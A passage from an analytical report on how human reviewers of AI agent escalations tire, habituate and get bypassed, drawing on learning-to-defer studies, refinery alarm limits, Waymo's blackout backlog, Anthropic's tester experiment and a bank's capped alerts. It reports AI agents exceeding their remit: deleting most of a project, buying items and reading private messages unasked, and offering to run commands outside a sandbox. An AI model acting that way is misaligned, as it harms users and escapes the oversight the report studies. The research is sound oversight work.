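The escalation rates that worked best in Turan's simulation don't carry over to ordinary work either. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous (83 of 125), so a policy that escalated 64% of all actions could in principle have escalated only dangerous ones. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and 1% were dangerous, escalating 64% would mean 640 reviews to find at most ten dangerous actions. Turan also notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulation probably understates how many dangerous actions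 get through.

### Rules that account for workload

An ordinary threshold applies to one action at a time, so it can escalate more actions than reviewers have time to check. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a form of learning to defer that assigns a whole batch of cases together, such as a day's work. One model estimates the chance that an automatic decision would be right. Another, trained on reviewers' past decisions, estimates the chance that each reviewer would be right on that case. The operator enters how many cases each reviewer can take, and an optimisation program looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions within those limits. The developers give more serious errors more weight when they train the two models.

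Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the model has a 60% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 70% chance. On the second, the model has a 55% chance and the reviewer has a 90% chance. The reviewer is more likely to be right on both, so a rule without a workload limit would hand over both. DeCCaF would hand over only the second, where review raises the chance of a correct decision by 35 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first.

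Alves and colleagues tested this on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between a classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts. They varied the costs and the number of flagged cases to create six scenarios. In one of these, with a missed fraud costing 1 and a false alarm 0.057, the average costs per 100 flagged cases were:

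| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |
| Earlier form of learning to defer | 3.63 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 |

DeCCaF cut costs by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the earlier form of learning to defer in five of the six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment.

The analysts were simulated and were as accurate on their last case as on their first, so DeCCaF can keep within a limit on their time but can't adjust for fatigue. Each analyst and the classifier also had to take about a tenth of the flagged cases, so people always handled roughly 90% of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence on how to divide work among reviewers than on when to escalate.

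In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a person's accuracy as changing with workload. Their system, FALCON, uses the current case and the number of cases the person has already handled in the session to decide whether the model or the person should classify the case. Each handover tires the person a little, which affects their accuracy on later cases.

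FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions. It earns a reward for each correct classification and incurs a penalty that grows whenever the person's share of the work is outside a preset range. The simulated person improves at first, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve. On one set of everyday images, the person's accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100%, and could eventually fall to between 40% and 50%.

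The researchers compared methods by their average accuracy across different divisions of work between person and model. FALCON scored 74.0 on the everyday images, against 71.0 for the best existing method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image collections. Its lead was larger when the person tired faster. With every method trained on a particular fatigue pattern, the lead was 0.8 points for a person who hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

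FALCON's tests didn't involve real reviewers either. In a section headed "Real-world Human Studies", Zhang and colleagues simulated a person classifying images of colon tissue. The simulated person's performance followed a published curve for radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still did best, but that result depends on whether the radiologists' curve suits classifying colon tissue.

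The radiologists' curve is much gentler than Turan's, in which the reviewer loses 80 percentage points in 40 reviews. The difference could reverse the choice of threshold. If the reviewers in the example with 1,000 actions caught 78% of harmful actions under the lighter load and 66% under the heavier one, the cautious threshold would stop more harmful actions than the looser one, 5.9 a day compared with 5.5. An operator who knows only that reviewers tire can't tell whether to escalate less, because a mild decline may let through fewer harmful actions than a looser threshold would.

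FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring to review and every error as equally serious. When only 1% of actions are harmful, catching them adds little to a reward based on accuracy. An operator would need to change the reward before using FALCON for escalations.

A simpler option is to count each person's reviews and, after a set number, escalate only higher-risk actions to them. But then a command that gets a review in the morning might run without one in the afternoon, though it is just as dangerous. If an action can wait, the operator could instead hold it until the reviewer has had a break or a colleague takes over.

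### Alarm limits in refineries and chemical plants

Control-room staff in refineries and chemical plants have a similar problem, and their industry sets numerical limits on alarms. Two of the main sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, plants often copy their targets directly from such publications and sometimes add their own limits for when to take action. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives these typical figures:

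| Measure, per member of staff | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% | over 5% |

Another article in Chemical Engineering gives similar limits. One alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable, and two every ten minutes, or about 300 a day, is the "maximum manageable". The article explains that each alarm requires several steps, some of which have to happen in order, and that staff have other work to do.

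The daily figures cover 24 hours. At the same rates, one reviewer on an eight-hour shift could handle 48 escalations comfortably and 96 at most. The cautious threshold would produce 108, which is over the maximum, and the looser one would produce 27, which is well within the comfortable range.

This comparison is rough. An alarm means that something in the plant needs a response, while a reviewer must judge whether an escalated action is harmful, which may take longer. Over eight hours without breaks, a reviewer has less than four and a half minutes for each of 108 escalations, or nearly 18 minutes for each of 27. The limits also concern how much work staff can manage, so a reviewer who stays within them could still approve harmful actions.

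Emerson gives a target of about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high, which keeps the most urgent alarms rare enough to stand out. When an agent uses the same kind of prompt for every escalation, the urgent ones don't stand out to reviewers in this way.

A daily average can also hide short periods when nobody can keep up. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, describes an alarm flood as a rate too high for staff to manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

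One fault can set off many alarms, so floods can be more common than they would be if alarms were independent. If 108 escalations were spread randomly over an eight-hour shift, a reviewer would get more than ten in any of the shift's 48 ten-minute periods only about once in 850 shifts. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, lightning disrupted the plant, and alarms came every two or three seconds for several hours. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how staff failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overflowed and led to an explosion. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two people had to deal with 275 alarms.

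### When many agents ask at once

A power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights and caused a spike in escalations from Waymo's driverless cars. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for an answer. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but the backlog of requests delayed some answers and added to congestion.

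In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said the first lights went out around noon and its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo says that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing by San Francisco's transport authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. The summary also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance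 for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires.

A modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose ten remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour between them. If 900 requests arrive in an hour, 300 are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits another half hour. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how far the requests exceeded its capacity.

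Turan's simulated reviewer answers every request but misses more harmful actions as the load grows. Waymo's overload caused delays instead, because a car that gets no answer stays where it is. Waiting may be a safe default for a coding agent about to delete a file, but a car stopped in a junction can block an ambulance. An operator therefore has to decide for each kind of action what the agent should do if nobody answers in time.

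Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the December outage, it began to adapt them to its larger fleet. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. It also receives an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. Neither the blog post nor the filing gives the number of times a remote worker told a car not to proceed, so it's unclear how much sending fewer requests reduces safety.

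## How reviewers change as escalations accumulate

Researchers programmed the simulated reviewers in the previous section to tire. There is less evidence about real reviewers, and much of it comes from Anthropic, whose auto mode takes over most of the reviewers' work.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

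The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also says how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this test, people blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the missed commands were probably harder for people too. Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

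The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

However, this decline explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept blocking 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, reducing the 910 misses by about 36. Even early in a session, they approved five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would have helped only a little, unless the testers had already picked up the habit of approving in other work.

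A smaller study outside Anthropic suggests the same. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day, so they had little time to tire. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the assistant overreached.

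### How far to trust the result

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. If the command tended to come later for testers who got through more prompts, the group that saw it late would contain more people who click quickly.

The whole decline could come from a difference in which testers reach the later prompts. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and block 25% of dangerous commands, the other 40% hurry and block 5%, and nobody changes during the session. If a random mix of testers sees the dangerous command early, they block it 17% of the time (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%). If only the hurried testers reach 50 prompts, the group that sees it late blocks it 5% of the time.

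Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group either. If 100 testers saw the command after 50 prompts, 5% would be five people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. So the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, since they had no code of their own to lose. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people may take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to explain a change in that product's default. A repeat by an outside team, with the command placed at random, would be more useful than a larger sample.

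Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′) or criterion (c). Suppose they rejected 3% of ordinary prompts early on, which is the rate among Claude Code users generally. Their d′ would then have been about 0.9, which is poor. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, their d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, and they could hardly have told dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected only 0.5% by then, their d′ would not have changed, and they would only have become more willing to approve.

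### What approval rates can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also propose fewer bad commands, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

Reviewers with the same high approval rate can differ greatly in how many harmful commands they stop. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands, and two reviewers each reject 30 prompts, so both approve 97%. One rejects all 10 harmful commands and 20 harmless ones. The other rejects 30 at random and stops, on average, 0.3 harmful commands. When harmful commands are this rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often a reviewer rejects harmless ones.

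Anthropic compares the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval, and suggests that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands. They may well do so, since plans are written to be read and arrive less often, but equal scrutiny could also produce both rates. A user can reject a plan over any one of its steps, so if users objected to 3% of steps, independently of each other, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. Users also reject plans that pose no danger because they would prefer a different approach.

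The 39% shows that users don't accept everything Claude presents to them, but only a count of known dangerous commands, like the one in the experiment, can show whether they would notice a dangerous command.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Experienced users more often let an agent run without approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

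Users with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users are still supervising, and requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

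The alternative is that experienced users have mostly stopped checking for danger, and interrupt for other reasons. The most common reasons for interruptions, as Claude classified them, give this some support:

| Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
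| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| Their requirements had changed | 5% |

None of these reasons for interrupting is specifically about preventing damage, although some corrections probably prevented some. If the shares are the same for experienced users, they interrupt to correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns (9% × 0.32).

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns doesn't show that users became more watchful, either. In the extreme case where people interrupt only in sessions with approvals switched off, new users would interrupt in 25% of turns in those sessions (5% ÷ 0.20) and experienced users in about 22% (9% ÷ 0.40). The overall rate would nearly double because the share of sessions without approvals doubled from 20% to 40%, even though the rate within those sessions fell slightly.

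Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they never liked. There is also a selection effect, since people who use an agent heavily may have been readier to trust it from the beginning. The analysis covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the analysis was published five months later had averaged about five a day.

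Interrupting an agent is a limited safeguard because harmful actions can be fast. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database may take one second. Someone watching the agent can stop it from spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but will often see a destructive command only after it has run. Watching works best where actions are reversible, as most code edits are.

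The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone. This figure is as uninformative as a high approval rate, since most of those steps probably needed no intervention.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The interruption rate was stable over time, but the researchers tracked it by calendar date rather than by each user's experience, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result.

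These users were plainly not passive. But the data also show how little general activity says about safety. The researchers sorted sessions by who had written the final code, and ran a tool that scans code for known kinds of security flaw:

| Who wrote the code | New flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.12 |
| Person and agent together | 0.15 |
| The agent (over 99% of lines) | 0.47 |

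Users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session, yet about four times as many flaws per line got into the code when the agent wrote nearly everything. Users also kept more of the agent's code in those sessions than when they wrote some themselves (65% against 56%), which, as Baumann and colleagues note, could mean either better code or less scrutiny. The agent may have produced more flaws in those sessions, so the comparison doesn't measure the share of flaws that users caught. It does suggest that people push back on problems they can see, such as a feature that doesn't work, but a security flaw often leaves the feature working. Among these early adopters, sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything grew from under 20% to over half of the total in eight months.

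In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents tested the agent's work and looked over its output, but their checks never turned up the evidence they needed to spot a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Reviewers like these wouldn't know when to ask for help, and a record of their clicks would make them look diligent.

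### Why scrutiny falls even without tiredness

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less to an alarm after a run of false ones. The cautious threshold in the earlier example, where reviewers opened 12 escalations for each harmful one, could produce this effect. Tiredness may contribute, but so can learning. Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how often prompts are dangerous. After five harmless prompts, a standard rule of probability (add one to the dangerous count and two to the total) gives a 1 in 7 chance that the next one is dangerous. After 50, the chance is 1 in 52. The reviewer therefore has good reason to look less closely at the fifty-first prompt than at the sixth.

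Signal detection theory gives the size of the effect for an ideal reviewer, who never tires and wants to get as many decisions right as possible. If q is the share of escalations that are harmful, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − q) ÷ q] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 2.3, like the reviewer in the example at the start of the report, this gives:

| Share of escalations that are harmful | Best c | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected |
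|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 87% | 13% |
| 8% | 1.1 | 54% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 20% | 0.1% |

When only 1% of escalations are harmful, this reviewer misses four in five of the harmful ones, despite still being just as good at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. Most alarming-looking commands are then false alarms, so rejecting them all would produce more wrong decisions than it prevented. A low hit rate can therefore be the correct response if the reviewer's goal is to minimize wrong decisions, but that goal is badly chosen.

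The formula treats a missed deletion and an unnecessary rejection as equally bad. If a miss is 100 times worse, the best criterion at a 1% base rate returns to almost zero and the hit rate to 87%. Reviewers see the effect of a rejection immediately, because the work stops, but they may never hear about a harmful action they approved. Telling them about those cases could raise the hit rate more than telling them to concentrate.

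Some reviewers may instead carefully read a share of escalations that roughly matches the share that turn out to matter, a pattern known as probability matching. In the earlier example, the cautious threshold escalated 108 actions a day, 9 of them harmful. A reviewer who carefully read one in twelve, chosen at random, and approved the rest would stop 0.75 harmful actions a day on average. The looser threshold escalated 27 actions a day, 7 of them harmful, so the same reviewer would read about one in four and stop about 1.8. If reviewers behave like this, needless escalations do more damage than the added workload alone would suggest.

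Seeing similar requests repeatedly can affect reviewers, apart from the total number they receive. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that the requests came to look similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Hospital software also shows doctors the same reminders repeatedly. In a 2017 study of one such system, Ancker and colleagues examined workload, the complexity of the work and repeated alerts as possible causes of alert fatigue. The cause matters to an operator because the remedies differ. Fewer escalations would lighten the workload, whereas grouping identical requests, or making unusual ones look different, would address repetition.

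If the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked less because they were tired, they should have recovered after a break, but not if they had learned that prompts are almost always harmless. The detection rate of the radiologists in the previous section fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, a relative drop of 15%. The testers' rate fell from 17% to 5%, a relative drop of about 70%, in half as many prompts. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but tiredness alone seems unlikely to explain so steep a drop.

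### Habits that build up over months

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. When asked how they handle requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). Thirty-four percent said they had become less careful over time.

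The interviews suggest that the main cause was familiarity with the requests, but that having too many to read and being near a deadline also contributed. One practitioner with three hours to deliver code described generating it, reading none of it, and shipping it once a test had passed. Trust also builds up, with 32% of those surveyed saying they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably.

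Such trust is reasonable if the agent is reliable, and some of Anthropic's data suggest that it can be. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the trust can be misplaced when the stakes change, because a developer who has watched 200 ordinary tasks go well has learned almost nothing about how the agent behaves with a production database.

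In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Reviewers who did this well could approve nearly everything and still catch most harmful actions. But this is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Users may not read the prompts, and so may not notice when one is about a deletion. The testers may also have been less careful because they had nothing of their own that could be deleted.

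The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, and their answers were not entirely consistent. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, but 70% said in a separate question that they pay close attention to permissions. The researchers suspect that more than a third have in fact become less careful. They also warn tool-makers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it can come from fatigue or hurry.

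### Loss of skill

A rested, attentive reviewer can still be unable to judge an action if they have gradually lost the knowledge needed for oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this loss separately from decision fatigue and from over-trust in automated outputs. In signal detection terms, fatigue and habit may move the reviewer's criterion, while loss of knowledge reduces sensitivity, the ability to tell good actions from bad ones. A change of attitude will not restore that ability.

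Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about its current state. They are then least prepared when they have to take over, which tends to happen at difficult moments.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, judging an agent's action requires knowledge of the field, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and the habit of doubting it. People keep these abilities by doing the work, but the agent now does it for them, so the longer they supervise an agent, the worse they become at it. Current designs, they argue, speed up this decline by giving the person little more to do than approve.

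Research links sustained use of AI with weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. Interviews have also shown experienced developers treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assuming that code was right if it passed its tests. Newcomers may be worse off, since they might never acquire the skill.

The authors take up the objection that people will adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, the objection runs, so the effects on thinking may be modest and temporary, and designers shouldn't build for a passing stage. Mitchell and colleagues give three replies:

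- A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions, which requires following a plan with many steps while it runs.
- Reports of trouble staying attentive are already accumulating, and an early study using brain recordings found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.
- Agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and some improvements make oversight harder. Better reasoning, for instance, has increased the rate at which models invent tools or misuse real ones.

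The first reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but people can learn hard tasks, as pilots and anaesthetists do when they supervise automated equipment. The second reply is weak as it stands, because writing essays is a different task from reviewing, and a developer who finds approval tedious may or may not be missing harmful actions. The third seems the strongest, because a reviewer's sense of what an agent gets wrong goes out of date when the model changes, though a newer model may also make fewer mistakes.

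The argument also may not apply to people whose whole job is to review escalations. Most of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, and they seem to lose skill because they no longer do that work themselves. Full-time reviewers see many more unusual cases than a developer would. They could get better at reviewing if they find out which of their decisions were wrong, but without that feedback they have little to learn from.

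Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without an agent, and that organisations rotate people between reviewing and other work. They also propose giving reviewers breaks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the action going ahead. A solo developer can't meet that last condition, because the person approving the command also wants the task finished.

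None of the studies described above tested the same reviewers months apart, so the disagreement about adaptation remains open. If people adapt, experienced reviewers should approve routine requests faster and still reject dangerous ones as often as before. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, reviewers' d′ should fall over the months even when they are rested, and fall most on unfamiliar cases.

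## How operators get around thresholds and shift them

Developers who tire of permission prompts can click through them, but coding agents commonly also let them write rules that approve certain actions in advance or turn the prompts off. Companies can similarly set the threshold so that it produces only as many escalations as their staff can handle. These changes are harder to detect than careless approvals because the actions never reach a reviewer, so there is no review decision to check.

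### Allow-rules and bypass mode

In Claude Code, an allow-rule lets the agent run any command that matches a pattern without asking. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62% had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

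Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python or Node. Allowing Python permits almost as much as allowing every shell command, because an agent that has to ask before using the delete command can write a one-line Python program that deletes the same file. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one (48% out of 49.5%). If they cover only users with a rule, about half did.

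The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command and people who never see a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of it. Some of those sessions may also have run in an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage.

Bypassing can still remove much of the protection. In the example at the start of this report, the threshold and reviewer together stop 60% of harmful actions. If a quarter of sessions skip both, and harmful actions are equally common in those sessions, the share stopped overall falls to 45%. The operator may not notice, since the hit rates of the threshold and the reviewer stay the same in the sessions that still use them.

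A strict threshold can drive people to bypass it. If it stops 60% of harmful actions when it is on, but annoys people into switching it off in 40% of sessions, it stops 36% overall. A looser threshold that stops 50% when it is on, and that people switch off in only 10% of sessions, stops 45% overall. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

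### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of coding agents that misused their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without approval, which is nicknamed "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision. Some incidents involved both problems.

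A poor approval prompt can let a user create a broad rule with a single click. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. Codex presented a dense shell script that checked for the file, changed it and searched the result. One option was to approve the script and not be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option just to change one word would also have let the agent edit other files with `sed -i` without asking.

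Users also removed protections that got in the way of a task. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work such as building or testing a program, the agent offers to run the failed command outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers lead people to disable the sandbox completely.

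We can't estimate from these reports how risky it is to switch off approval. People rarely post about sessions in which nothing happened, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness that hadn't demonstrably harmed anyone. User review was also the least common of the three sources of failure the researchers identified. The model's mistakes played a part in 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software in 218, so many of these cases would also have needed a fix elsewhere.

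### Rules written in advance

People might make better decisions if they set rules calmly before the work starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

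One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the group the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The rules gave worse protection than case-by-case decisions. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, the group with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). In the full sample, shown in the table, the gap was 20 points (8 to 32), but that sample isn't fully randomised because the researcher later recruited more people for the rules group alone.

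| | Case by case | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The main reason is that the rules usually left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

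It's less clear why this group approved so much. Selection explains part of the difference in approval rates, because people who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see those prompts, and those who did see them were probably more permissive to begin with. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less in total, since that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since the group with model review saw about as many. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them. All three groups reported a high sense of control, and the rules group's ratings didn't differ reliably from the others'.

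Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private-information actions, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". All such actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, and a firm rule is risky for such a broad category.

The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Developers who use coding agents also seem to use rules differently from the participants, who mostly kept the prompts and approved them. A developer who allows every Python command removes the prompts. Narrower rules, for example by recipient or amount, might have worked better than the four broad categories, but the experiment didn't test them.

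### Fitting the threshold to the staff

An organisation can also set a threshold to fit its budget. The best-documented example comes from American banks, which have to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the government. Their software raises alerts and investigators review them, much as reviewers do with an agent's escalations.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank ran this system. (FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, enforces these rules.) From at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It ran 22 kinds of check and capped the six that produced the most alerts. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the bank handled was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". As late as 2012, when the bank had more than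 $340 billion in assets, it employed 30 investigators.

When the number of alerts is fixed, the threshold changes with the amount of suspicious activity. If that activity doubles, the score needed to trigger an alert rises, even though nobody has decided that the extra activity is acceptable. The same would happen if an operator capped an agent's escalations at 27 a day and the agent's output doubled.

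From 2007, the bank's investigators reviewed a sample of cases just below the alert limits to find out what the caps missed. In November 2011, staff concluded that over the past year an average of 50% of the transactions in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they showed it was failing to address a continuing problem.

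A rate of 50% just below the threshold is very high compared with this report's running example, where only 8% of escalations above the cautious threshold are harmful. Under the cost rule, a review with a 50% chance of finding a problem is worthwhile unless it costs more than half as much as missing the problem. A suspicious activity report isn't proof of a crime, but the system's purpose was to file such reports.

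Another of the bank's rules worked like a "don't ask again" option. Once an account had triggered an alert, the same kind of check couldn't flag it again for 90 days, however suspicious its later activity looked. A limited review of three checks in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been worth investigating.

The bank later reviewed past activity, mostly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, on activity that the suppressed alerts had hidden. Before then, the chief compliance officer had removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive, and staff hadn't volunteered information about them to the bank's regulator. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for these and other violations.

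This case involves one bank, and its software monitored customers rather than an AI agent, so it doesn't show how common the practice is among companies that run agents. But the incentives are similar. Reviewers cost money, and testing actions below the threshold takes up their time and may show that the company needs more reviewers.

Capping the workload can be justified, because reviewers who see fewer escalations may catch more of the harmful ones, as an earlier section explained. But U.S. Bank used its caps to save on staff, and kept them after its own tests had shown how much it was missing because of them.

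### Satisfying the attention check

Some organisations may try to keep reviewers attentive by measuring them, for example by tracking whether they spend a minimum time on each escalation. Reviewers can then learn to satisfy the measure without being more attentive.

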